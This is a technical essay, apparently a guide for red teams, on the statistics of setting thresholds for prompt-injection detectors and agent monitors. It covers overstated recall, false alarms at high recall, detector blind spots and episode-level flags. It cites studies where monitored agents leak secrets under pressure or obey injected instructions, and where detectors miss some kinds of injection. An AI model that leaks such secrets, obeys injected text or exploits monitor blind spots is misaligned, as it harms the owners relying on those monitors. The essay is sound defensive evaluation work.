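If many red teams repeated this exercise with the same detector, all of them would report 90% recall, but their thresholds would differ. One team in twenty would get a threshold above 2.43, with a true recall below 72% and a measured false-positive rate below 0.8%. One in twenty would get a threshold below 1.27, with a true recall above 95% and a false-positive rate above 10%. The teams with the lowest false-positive rates would publish the most impressive results, even though their thresholds would miss the most attacks.

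When the reported detection rate is 100%, the threshold depends on a single attack, the one with the lowest score, and the results vary even more. With 20 attacks, the false-positive rate at that threshold is typically about 12%, but one team in twenty would measure less than 2.8% and one in twenty more than 42%.

### Choosing the target after seeing the scores

The bounds in the table assume that the team chose k in advance. In practice, a team may try to catch all 20 attacks, find the false alarms intolerable, try 19, then 18, and stop when the false-positive rate looks acceptable.

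For thresholds that catch 20, 19 and 18 of 20 attacks, the lower bounds on recall are 86.1%, 78.4% and 71.7%. Each bound has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold's true recall, and the chance that at least one does is 9.7%. If a team picks a threshold after seeing these results, its error rate can therefore be as high as 9.7%, almost twice the 5% it states. The actual error rate depends on how the team picks. Picking by the lowest false-positive rate is risky, because that rate is lowest when chance has put the threshold too high.

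Removing a low-scoring attack has a similar effect. Suppose the lowest-scoring of the 20 successes is an outlier, and the team rereads the run and decides that the attack did not really succeed. It sets the threshold at the next score and reports "19 of 19, lower bound 85%". If the attack did succeed, the threshold is at the second-lowest of 20 scores, where recall averages 90.5% and the lower bound is 78.4%. The team may have made the decision honestly, but it would not have reread the run if the score had been high. Judges should therefore decide which attacks succeeded without seeing the detector's scores.

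Choosing the threshold from clean data alone, for example by limiting false positives, avoids overstating recall. The attacks then have no influence on the threshold, so the share caught is a fair estimate of recall, but the measured false-positive rate may be lower than the true rate.

### Choosing the best of many detectors

Teams often compare several detectors, or probes trained on each layer of a model, and keep the best one. This selection can produce a perfect score by luck, even when the thresholds were set in advance.

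Suppose a team tests 20 candidates on the same ten successful attacks, and each candidate has a true recall of 80%. The probability that a given candidate catches all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one catches all ten is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The team therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one detector with "100% recall", even though every candidate misses one attack in five. On average, it will find two such detectors.

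The usual lower bound for ten of ten is 74%, which would still be correct in this case. But if every candidate had a true recall of 70%, at least one of the 20 would catch all ten attacks 44% of the time, and each time the bound would be too high. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the team can divide that rate by the number of candidates, which lowers the bound for ten of ten to (0.05/20)^(1/10), or 55%.

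Real candidates are correlated. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to miss the same attacks, so trying 20 layers gives fewer chances of a lucky result than trying 20 unrelated detectors. A correction that assumes independence is therefore stricter than it needs to be, but a reader can't apply any correction without knowing how many candidates the team tried.

Setting thresholds retrospectively gives every candidate detector perfect recall on the known attacks, so the team will naturally keep the one with the fewest false alarms. Suppose the team has 20 detectors that all behave like the one in the running example, with independent errors, and sets each one's threshold at its lowest score among 20 successful attacks. A typical candidate has a false-positive rate of about 12%, while the best of the 20 typically has a rate of about 2.3%. The detectors are equally good, and the best one has fewer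 false positives only because its threshold is the highest. The team would report 100% recall at a 2.3% false-positive rate, but the detector's true recall is typically about 84%.

Tuning a detector's settings when the correct answers are known is a milder form of the same selection. Some of the detectors of tampered labels in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compare each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, so someone has to choose how many neighbours to use. On the harder of two tasks, no rule that a defender could apply matched the best choice at every number of deletions, and one rule scored 0.106 lower than the best choice on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. The paper acknowledges that its nearest-neighbour results on that task include a tuning advantage that a real defender would not have.

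### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers, who call the threshold a cutoff, have measured this kind of optimism in both simulated and real patients. They usually choose the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, rather than one that fixes recall at 90 or 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. Maximising the index can overstate both sensitivity and specificity, because chance raises the index at some cutoffs and the rule picks the highest value. Because the rules differ, the sizes of the errors below do not transfer directly to a detector with a fixed recall target.

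Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis*, simulated studies from known distributions. In one set of 1,000 studies, each had 50 people, about 30 of them ill. Ill people scored two standard deviations higher on the test, on average, than healthy people. At the cutoff chosen in each study, apparent sensitivity averaged 86.6% and true sensitivity 83.8%. The gap was larger for specificity, which averaged 87.4% apparent and 81.6% true, partly because the studies had fewer healthy people than ill ones.

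Cilluffo and colleagues also chose the cutoff on two thirds of each sample and measured sensitivity on the remaining third. Measured sensitivity then averaged 83.6%, almost identical to the true 83.7%, but it varied more between studies, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points instead of 9.

The bias shrinks as studies get larger. For a test with the same separation between the groups, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% at the best possible cutoff. In simulated studies with 20 ill and 20 healthy people, the median estimate of each is 90%, and 60% of the studies overstate them by more than five points. With 100 people in each group, the median is 86%, but 27% of the studies still overstate them by more than five points. The average bias changes little when the distributions are skewed instead of normal.

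Simulations depend on assumed distributions, so it is useful to repeat the exercise with real answers. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a widely used nine-item questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, 4,541 of whom had major depression. They treated this pool as the whole population, in which the best cutoff was 8 points, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random studies of each of four sizes from the pool and selected the best cutoff for each study from its own data.

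| Participants per study | With depression, on average | Sensitivity error, cutoff chosen from the data | Sensitivity error, cutoff pre-set at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | about 20 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | about 50 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | about 100 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of the population value at every sample size. Nine in ten participants were not depressed, so even a small study had enough of them to estimate specificity well. A red team with 20 successful attacks and 2,000 clean runs has the same kind of imbalance, so its estimate of recall is also less reliable than its estimate of specificity.

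The errors in the table compare each study's apparent sensitivity with the population's sensitivity at a cutoff of 8, not at the cutoff the study chose, so they combine optimism with real changes in sensitivity from moving the cutoff. However, apparent sensitivity was too high on average even in the studies whose best cutoff was 8. A study is more likely to settle on 8 if that cutoff happens to detect an unusually large share of its depressed participants, so selection biases the result even when the chosen cutoff is correct.

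The cutoffs also varied from study to study. Among studies of 100 people, they ranged from 2 to 21 on a scale that ends at 27, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of them. Among studies of 1,000, the range was 5 to 11. Levis and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier 13,255-participant study of a postnatal-depression questionnaire, where sensitivity was overstated by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

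This instability has affected practice. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of about 20 depressed participants. In 76% of them, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampling results suggest that much of this variation is chance, since all the random studies came from one population, though many researchers conclude that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. Chance may also explain why a security team finds a different best threshold for each of its agents.

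A detector's ranking ability can be well established while its best threshold remains uncertain. *Beyond Modified Transudates* tests a laboratory index for a viral disease in cats on new animals, using a pre-set cutoff of 7.54. A cutoff of 6.3, chosen from the new data, gave the same sensitivity (97.8%) and specificity (88.1%). When the researchers resampled the data 3,000 times, the middle 95% of the chosen cutoffs ran from 3.62 to 17.42. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking ability, varied much less, from 0.924 to 0.990.

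### Twenty out of twenty pieces of fabric

Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, built a camera system for small garment factories in Bangladesh. The first stage scores each image of fabric by how badly a small neural network reconstructs it, and a slower detector examines only the images that score above a threshold. The test set had 20 defective images and 229 clean ones, and the first stage flagged all 20 defective images.

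They chose the threshold on those same 249 images to favour recall, and they say so repeatedly. They call the result "an in-sample calibration outcome" and give its two-sided 95% interval as 83 to 100%. They also list the small number of defects and the lack of a calibration set among the work's main limitations.

Despite that caution, their interval holds for new defects from the same source if the images are independent and they intended from the start to catch every defect. Their threshold is then at or below the lowest of the 20 defect scores, so the argument from sorted scores applies. The interval would not hold if they chose 20 of 20 after trying other targets, and it is unclear from their account which they did.

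The false positives are a bigger problem. At this threshold, the first stage also flagged 113 of the 229 clean images (49.3%), so 85% of the images it passed on were false alarms. Hossen and colleagues had earlier used separate clean images to derive a threshold that should flag about 1% of them. That threshold was 7.7 times higher than the one they used. They did not measure recall at the higher threshold, so we don't know how many of the 20 defects it would still have flagged.

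They also decline to count one extra detection as evidence of an improvement over a simpler version of the first stage, which caught 19 of 20 defects at the same threshold. Their evidence for the newer version is that it flagged 113 clean images while the simpler one flagged 140, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the second stage, they compared three models on 202 images and reported the best model's accuracy on those same images. They acknowledge that this figure is also biased upwards, because they used the same images to choose the model and to measure its accuracy.

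### When a retrospective threshold is fair

Researchers who use retrospective thresholds only to compare detectors or to find an upper limit on performance can reply that they never meant to deploy those thresholds. This defence is sound under conditions that a reader can check.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compares defences using thresholds chosen after the outcomes are known. Its attacker alters 1,500 labels among 50,000 training images, for example by labelling trucks as deer. At 90% recall on this task, the paper's own audit deletes 69 correctly labelled images, while an established defence called SPECTRE deletes 8,555. Comparing the two at a fixed number of deletions would favour whichever defence suited that number. With 1,500 altered labels, choosing the threshold afterwards overstates recall by only 0.06 percentage points, far too little to explain a hundredfold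 difference.

With 20 attacks, the same comparison could be badly misleading. Two identical detectors, each with its threshold set at its lowest attack score, might show false-positive rates of 3% and 40% by chance. Both detectors catch every attack in the sample, but their true recall at those thresholds can differ, so with so few attacks a small difference in false-positive rates is weak evidence that one detector is better.

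Even a fair comparison at 90% recall does not show that a defender can reach that recall. The paper's deployable rule slightly exceeds 90% on the truck-to-deer task but reaches only 67.7% on the dog-to-cat task. The 2,082 correctly labelled images that the audit flags at 90% recall on the dog-to-cat task therefore do not describe how the audit performs when deployed.

The competing methods also need the same information. SPECTRE never reached 90% recall on the dog-to-cat task, even after deleting half of every class. When the researchers gave it the attacker's target class, which no defender would know, it reached 82.8% recall and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images, roughly matching their own audit.

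Choosing a threshold with the labels known gives an upper limit on performance, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a success. *PIDS-Bench* searched for a threshold using the labels of its hardest harmless inputs. Among thresholds that caught at least half of the attacks, the lowest false-positive rate was 15.5%, about three times the 5% reference.

An oracle threshold can also show why a detector fails. *Confidently Wrong* first set thresholds on one collection of inputs and applied them to others, and recall was often poor. It then reset each threshold to flag 1% of the new collection's harmless inputs. Meta's larger detector still missed 68% of indirect injections with harmful content and 96% of those that tried to hijack the model's task. Its scores do not separate these attacks from harmless text at that false-positive rate, so the detector needs to change. The scores from a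 language model used as a judge still separated the two groups, so the threshold was at fault.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) studies prompt-injection detectors that can allow an input, block it or defer it to a reviewer, and it separates thresholds set before the test from those found afterward. The researchers fitted the detectors' settings on 2,000 examples and the reviewer's on another 1,000, then froze everything before testing on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless inputs. They also report how much a detector would have had to defer in that test to reach a target miss rate. Finding that point required the test labels, and they present it as a description of how well the detector ranks inputs, not as a threshold to deploy.

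## How false positives grow as the required recall approaches 100 percent

Testing more attacks makes a retrospective threshold less optimistic, but it does not reduce the false positives that come with high recall. A team would face them even if it knew its detector's exact score distributions. In the running example we know those distributions, so we can calculate the false-positive rate at any recall.

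### The cost of each further attack

Attack scores have mean 3 and clean scores mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. To catch a share r of the attacks, the threshold has to lie z_r below 3, where z_r is the value that exceeds a share r of a standard normal distribution. For 90% recall, z_r is 1.28 and the threshold is 1.72. A clean run scores at or above the threshold 3 − z_r with probability

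clean false-positive rate = Φ(z_r − 3)

| Recall | Threshold | Clean false-positive rate | Clean runs flagged, of 2,000 | Extra clean runs flagged per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 0.13% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 86 | 52 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 175 | 154 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 25% | 501 | 1,190 |
| 99.9% | −0.09 | 54% | 1,072 | 11,800 |

The last column shows how many more clean runs the detector flags for each additional attack it catches when the threshold is lowered slightly. The figures are for traffic with 100 clean runs for every successful attack, the ratio in the red team's sample. The number rises from about 52 at 90% recall to about 1,190 at 99% recall.

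The slope of the ROC curve determines how many false positives each gain in recall adds. At any threshold, the slope is the height of the attack distribution at that score divided by the height of the clean distribution. A score of 3 is 90 times as common among attacks as among clean runs, so lowering the threshold there adds far more recall than false positives. At a score of 1.5, the two heights are equal. That threshold gives 93.3% recall, and below it each further percentage point of recall adds more than one percentage point to the false positive rate. The lowest-scoring attacks have scores that are most common among clean runs, so catching the last few adds the most false positives per attack.

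A medical example shows the same pattern. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) introduces sensitivity and specificity with data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The test is PSA density, which is the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate. Men at or above the cutoff would have a biopsy.

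| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers caught, of 499 | Men without cancer flagged, of 1,663 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 72% | 57% | about 359 | about 715 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 16% | 489 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 3% | about 497 | about 1,613 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.08 catches about 130 more cancers and sends about 685 more men without cancer for a biopsy, or roughly five for each extra cancer. Lowering it again to 0.05 catches only eight more cancers and flags another 213 men without cancer, or roughly 27 for each extra cancer. (The counts for 0.15 and 0.05 are estimates from rounded percentages.) At the lowest cutoff, about 23.6% of the flagged men have cancer, compared with 23.1% of all men in the study, so a positive result barely raises the probability that a man has cancer.

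### Two detectors with the same area under the curve

The running example gives attack and clean scores the same spread. The general formula for two normal distributions, as *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* states it, is

recall = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

Here a is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the attack scores, and b is the standard deviation of the clean scores divided by that of the attack scores. Solving for the false-positive rate gives Φ((z_r − a)/b), which becomes Φ(z_r − 3) when a is 3 and b is 1.

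Scores often vary more across a mixture of attack techniques than across clean runs. Suppose a second detector gives attacks a mean score of 3.82 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and scores clean runs as in the running example. The area under its ROC curve is also the same, 0.983. At 90% recall, the second detector flags 2.9% of clean runs, compared with 4.3% for the first. At 95% recall, the two are almost equal. But at 99% recall, the second flags 37% of clean runs, compared with 25% for the first, and at 99.9% recall it flags 79%, compared with 54%.

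Unequal spreads make the ROC curve lopsided. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes curves that skew towards the left-hand axis and others that skew towards the upper one. The second detector's curve skews left, so it rises steeply while false positives are rare, then approaches 100% recall slowly. A team that needs 99% recall should therefore compare detectors at 99% recall, because the area under the curve and the results at 90% recall won't show which detector is better at 99%.

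### Attacks that score like clean runs

In both examples, attack scores thin out gradually towards the clean scores. A detector can also have a blind spot, a kind of attack that it can't distinguish from clean runs. Suppose 5% of successful attacks have the same score distribution as clean runs, and the other 95% score higher than every clean run.

This detector reaches 95% recall with no false positives. To catch any of the remaining attacks, the threshold has to move down into the clean scores, where it flags the same share of blind-spot attacks as of clean runs. Recall is then 0.95 + 0.05 × the false-positive rate, so for any recall r of at least 95%,

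clean false-positive rate = (r − 0.95) / 0.05

Between 95% and 100% recall, each additional percentage point of recall raises the false positive rate by 20 percentage points. The rate is 20% at 96% recall and 80% at 99%. The only way to guarantee 100% recall is to flag everything.

In *Formal contaminated binormal model*, Dorfman and Berbaum (2001) developed a version of this model for medical data with very few false positives despite many normal patients. It assumes that a proportion of abnormal cases yields no usable signal and has the same distribution as the normal cases. The model can therefore fit a study that recorded no false positives but missed some abnormal cases, without giving an estimate of perfect performance.

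A real detector can have both a blind spot and a gradual tail. If 5% of attacks score like clean runs and the rest follow the running example's attack distribution, the false-positive rate is 7.8% at 90% recall, 23% at 95% and 80% at 99%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* gives evidence that existing prompt-injection detectors miss some kinds of injection. It reports tests on BIPIA, a benchmark with injections hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. With each method's threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, a detector called Sheltron caught 87% of injections that changed how the model answered the user's question, for example by reversing the text, but only 16% of one class of injections in code.

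A language model used as a judge missed different kinds of injection. It caught 69% and 61% of the two classes of code injection but only 1% of injections that changed how the question was answered, the same rate as if it had scored them exactly like clean text at this threshold. The judge's prompt was about actions the user had not asked for, which may explain the difference, but the study included no other prompts.

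Injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest class for most methods to catch. PIGuard, a detector trained on other BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them. The next best method caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%.

### Telling a gradual tail from a blind spot

To look for a blind spot, a team can calculate the share of clean runs that score at least as high as each successful attack. This share is the false-positive rate the team would have to accept to catch that attack.

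In the running example, the share exceeds 25% for one attack in 100 and 50% for about one in 740. The attacks with the highest shares are at the end of a continuous tail that includes many attacks with moderately high shares. With the 5% blind spot, the share is zero for most attacks and can fall anywhere between 0 and 100% for the rest, and one attack in 40 has a share above 50%. A large gap between the main group and a few scattered attacks therefore suggests a blind spot.

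The ROC curve can also show a blind spot if its axes use normal quantiles, with Φ⁻¹(recall) plotted against Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate). If attack and benign scores are both normally distributed, the plot is a straight line with slope b. With a blind spot, the curve flattens near 95% recall in this example, while false positives keep rising.

Neither check works well with 20 attacks. If 5% of attacks belong to the blind spot, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of them, and the red team would then see perfect separation between attacks and clean runs. A team needs 59 successful attacks to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the blind spot, the same number it needs to show 95% recall without a miss.

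One low-scoring attack could belong to either pattern. The team should read that run, work out what is unusual about the attack, and write more attacks of the same kind with different wording. If those also score like clean runs at several thresholds, the detector has a blind spot. The new attacks don't belong in the overall recall figure because the team chose to write them, so they don't show how common the blind spot is in real traffic.

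A modest change to the threshold can raise recall modestly when attack scores tail off gradually, but if the detector has a blind spot, the team needs to retrain it to respond to the missed kind of attack or add another detector that does.

### Why the false-positive rate at 100 percent recall depends on the sample

Researchers sometimes report a detector's false-positive rate at 100% recall, meaning the rate when the threshold equals the lowest attack score in the test. In the running example, scores are normally distributed and have no minimum, so catching every possible attack would require flagging everything, for a false-positive rate of 100%. The reported rate instead depends on how low the lowest attack score in the test happened to be.

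A threshold with true recall r catches all n attacks with probability rⁿ. A threshold set at the lowest of n attack scores therefore has a median true recall of 0.5^(1/n), the value of r at which rⁿ = 0.5. For 20 attacks, the median is 96.6%, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 12% under the running example's formula.

The table gives the typical rate for tests of different sizes and the range containing the middle 90% of results. The last column gives the typical rate for the detector with a 5% blind spot and otherwise perfect separation.

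| Successful attacks tested | Running example: typical rate at 100% recall | Running example: middle 90% of tests | 5% blind spot: typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.9–33% | 0% |
| 20 | 12% | 2.8–42% | 32% |
| 100 | 30% | 13–61% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 40–81% | 99% |

The detector is the same in every row of a column. Adding attacks to a test can only lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, so a more thorough test can make the detector look worse. A company that tests ten attacks and reports "100% recall at 7% false positives" may have the same product as one that tests 1,000 and reports 58% false positives. The larger test also gives much stronger evidence about recall, with a lower bound of 99.7% compared with 74% for the smaller test.

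The blind spot makes the contrast more extreme. About 60% of tests with ten attacks include no blind-spot attack, so the detector typically reaches 100% recall with no false positives. With 1,000 attacks, it typically has to flag 99% of clean runs to reach 100% recall.

A lower recall target gives a more stable false-positive rate. In the running example, the typical rate at a measured recall of 90% is 3.0% with 20 attacks, 4.0% with 100 and about 4.3% with 1,000. The smaller tests still understate the long-run rate of 4.3% because of optimism, but the figure approaches that rate as the test grows. Two false-positive rates at "100% recall" are comparable only if the tests used the same attacks, or at least the same number of independent attacks from the same source, and even that comparison is noisy with small samples.

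### When no threshold is good enough

The false-positive rate at a given recall depends as much on the harmless prompts in the test as on the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* tests prompt-injection detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about security or requests for help with system prompts. One detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, caught 98.4% of injections at a threshold that flagged only 1% of the ordinary prompts.

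However, the same detector flagged 38% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks at the default threshold of 0.5. In one training run, 32.1% of these prompts scored at least 0.9 and 62.8% scored at most 0.1, so raising the threshold from just above 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the false-positive rate only from about 37% to 32%.

The study then tried every threshold for three detectors. No threshold kept F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the attack-like prompts from public datasets. The lowest average false-positive rates at thresholds that met the F1 requirement were 22.6% for the DeBERTa detector, 27.7% for one based on the smaller model DistilBERT, and 24.1% for a simple model that counts words and phrases.

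Using the labels to choose thresholds did not remove the trade-off either. The search described earlier found no usable threshold for the DeBERTa detector at a 5% false-positive rate. The DistilBERT detector had a threshold that reached that rate, but its recall there was only 78.9%.

Rescaling a detector's scores doesn't reduce its false positives at a given recall. *PIDS-Bench* recalibrated the two fine-tuned detectors so that their scores were closer to the actual probability of an injection. This roughly halved the calibration error but left the inputs in the same order, and any adjustment that preserves the order also preserves the ROC curve.

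Adding 419 harmless, security-related prompts to the training set cut the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate on specially written prompts from 48% to 0.1%. The rate on prompts from public datasets hardly changed, going from 31.4% to 31.0%, because the added prompts more closely resembled the specially written ones.

All these rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, so they do not predict the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. They matter most for an agent that handles a lot of security-related text, such as one that helps engineers write prompts or review incident reports.

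### From rates to workload

The number of false alarms per successful attack depends on how common those attacks are, as well as on the false-positive rate. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a successful attack. At 99% recall, the detector in the running example has a false-positive rate of 25%, so it flags about 2,500 of the other 9,999 runs.

The share of flags that are real is called precision, or positive predictive value in medicine. Monaghan and colleagues give its formula, which in the terms used here is

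precision = (recall × attack rate) / (recall × attack rate + false-positive rate × (1 − attack rate))

At 99% recall, with an attack rate of 0.01% and a false-positive rate of 25%, precision is about 0.04%, so about one flag in 2,500 is an actual attack. At 90% recall, the detector raises about 430 false alarms per attack, and at 50% recall it raises about 13.

Whether 2,500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person spends two minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. If another language model checks each one in about a second, the speed Kale and Vishwanath assume for a follow-up check, the review takes 42 minutes. If each flag blocks the run, a quarter of the agent's legitimate work stops.

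An owner might want at least one flag in ten to be a successful attack. At this attack rate, the running example's threshold would have to rise to about 3.43, where the detector flags 0.03% of clean runs. It would then catch a third of successful attacks, even though the area under the ROC curve is 0.983.

Detectors also flag failed attacks. If 5% of attempts succeed, there are 19 failed attempts for each success, and the detector may flag most of them. Because these runs contain attacks, it is better to count them separately than as false alarms.

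*PIDS-Bench* held each detector's measured recall and false-positive rate fixed and calculated how precision would change as attacks became rarer. With 10 injections for every 90 harmless inputs, the DeBERTa detector's precision was 0.893. With one injection for every 999 harmless inputs, it was 0.070, so 93% of the flags would be false alarms. The DistilBERT detector's precision fell from 0.813 to 0.038 over the same range. If one input in 10,000 were an injection, the same error rates would give the DeBERTa detector a precision of about 0.007.

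Jacob and colleagues evaluate detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1% because attacks are rare. At that rate, their detector caught 65.3% of injections, while PromptGuard, the best earlier detector they tested, caught 9.4%. If one input in 10,000 is an injection, a 0.1% rate produces about ten false alarms for every injection, or about 15 for every injection their detector catches. Even the better detector misses about a third of injections, so current practice is far from requiring 99% recall.

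### How flags add up over an episode

An agent may call tools dozens of times during one task, and a monitor that scores every call can raise a false alarm on each one. If a flag stops the whole task, the owner needs to know the share of attack-free tasks that get at least one flag.

Suppose the detector flags a clean call with probability p, and an episode has n calls. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the probability of at least one flag, if the calls are independent, as

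1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a probability p of a false flag, independent of the other calls, the probability of at least one false flag in an episode of n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, this is 22.6% for five calls, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Without independence, the probability can be as low as p, if all the false flags fall in the same episodes, or as high as np (up to a maximum of 100%), if no episode has more than one. For ten calls, those limits are 5% and 50%. A team therefore can't work out the per-episode rate from the per-call rate alone, however precisely it measures the per-call rate.

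*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports false positive rates per output and per task for 339 clean tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated office, bank, travel and messaging environment. The outputs came from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and at least one output in 59.8% of the tasks. One false alarm, on a message confirming a password update, received the maximum score of 1.00. A detector from ProtectAI had almost the same rate per output, 30.1%, but flagged at least one output in 69.1% of the tasks. The 95% intervals for the task rates overlap, so chance could explain some of the difference. An earlier ProtectAI detector flagged only 3.5% of outputs but 12.4% of tasks, which is close to the highest possible task rate with 3.5 outputs per task.

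*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* measured the effect over longer episodes. In its simulated workplace, one agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and another spent up to 20 rounds pressing it to reveal the secret. Before each call, a linear probe scored how likely the call was to leak the secret. The threshold flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret.

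On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). In episodes where the agent resisted the pressure throughout, it flagged 5.5% of calls. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent and occurred at the nominal 5% rate, about 69% of the episodes would have had at least one. Only 59% did, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. Stopping the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most of the episodes in which it behaved correctly. Because the agent was under pressure in these episodes, the 59% is not a false-positive rate on attack-free traffic.

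About 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. This precision is high partly because leaks were common in the test, where 38 of 1,825 calls were leaks.

The study also tested a threshold set to flag only about 5% of the episodes where the agent resisted. At that threshold, the probe caught 21% of leaking calls instead of 82%. It raised a flag by the time of the first leak in 10 of the 38 episodes with leaks (26%). The researcher chose this threshold using the test episodes, to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen using the training episodes, with the same 5% target, flagged 29% of the resisting test episodes.

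The running example gives a similar result if we apply its scores to single calls and assume that each attack consists of one malicious call. A per-call false-positive rate of 5% allows a recall of 91%. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% per episode of 23 independent calls requires a per-call rate of about 0.22%, which lowers recall to 56%.

Gao's experiment applied a similar limit to repeated attempts. An agent made ten attempts at each task after reading an injected instruction, and a probe scored each attempt by how likely the agent was to obey. Gao set the threshold in advance so that no more than 5% of tasks should have a false positive, meaning a flagged attempt in which the agent did not obey. The probe's area under the ROC curve for single attempts was 0.922, but at this threshold it caught the agent in none of the 38 tasks where the agent obeyed. If the tasks are independent,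 the 95% upper bound on the probe's recall is 7.6%. Gao treats the result as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 such tasks.

Combining flags across an episode can also exaggerate recall. If a team counts an attacked episode as caught whenever the monitor flags any of its calls, a monitor that flags 5% of calls at random will appear to catch 69% of attacked episodes with 23 calls each. A fair test either requires the flag to fall on the malicious call or compares the share of attacked episodes flagged with the share of clean episodes of the same length flagged.

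## Setting a threshold that can be used in deployment

The detector in the running example reaches 95% recall at a threshold of 1.36, where it flags 8.8% of clean runs. A real red team doesn't know the full distribution of attack scores, so it has to estimate that threshold from a sample. If the sample lacks low-scoring attacks, the estimate will be too high. To promise 95% recall, a team has to allow for this error, which takes more attacks than most teams have and adds false positives.

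### The order of work

The procedure has five steps.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the target recall, the confidence required, the highest acceptable clean false-positive rate and the rule that will turn scores into a threshold.
2. Divide the successful attacks into training, calibration and test sets, keeping each family of attacks in a single set. Divide the clean runs too.
3. Train the detector, score the calibration set and apply the rule.
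4. Freeze the threshold, then measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set.
5. Accept the threshold if both results meet the limits from step 1. Otherwise reject it, and collect new test data before trying another.

A confidence of 95% means that at most one in twenty teams that follow the procedure end up with a threshold whose true recall is below the target.

*Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides its patients in a similar way, using one part of the data to train the scores, another to set the thresholds, and a third to measure the errors that the thresholds do not directly limit. The split is random, which is reasonable for patients but not for attacks that share a template, because variants of one wording would end up in all three parts. Having trained on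 that wording, the detector would score the calibration attacks higher than unfamiliar ones, and the threshold would be set too high. The test set would not reveal the problem because it would contain the same wording.

The sample sizes below assume independent attacks. A cautious team would therefore read them as numbers of templates.

### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Neyman-Pearson classification, based on Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's work on hypothesis tests, limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Here, the limit applies to missed successful attacks, and false alarms are the error to minimise. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a rule for setting the threshold of any detector that produces a score. Their version limits how often protected cases score too high.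 Wang and colleagues state the rule for the opposite direction, which is the one needed here because successful attacks should score at or above the threshold.

Suppose the calibration set has n successful attacks and the target recall is r. The team sets the threshold at the k-th lowest attack score, where k is the largest number that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, 1 − r) ≤ k − 1) ≤ 5%

The left-hand side is the probability that the threshold is too high. The team applies the earlier argument from sorted scores in reverse, starting from the lower bound it wants and solving for k.

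The table gives the number of calibration attacks at which the rule first permits each threshold.

| Target recall | Lowest score (k = 1) | Second-lowest (k = 2) | Third-lowest (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A team with 100 calibration attacks and a 95% recall target would use the second-lowest attack score as its threshold. The sixth-lowest score, which many people would use because 95 of the 100 attacks score at or above it, gives a true recall below 95% in 62% of samples.

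Tong, Feng and Li showed the same failure in a simulation. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them in the protected class, and for each data set picked the threshold that held the observed error on that class to 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true error within 5%. Having about 500 protected cases, a large sample by red-team standards, did not prevent this, because the true error is about as likely to be above the limit as below it when the threshold is set to put the observed error exactly at the limit.

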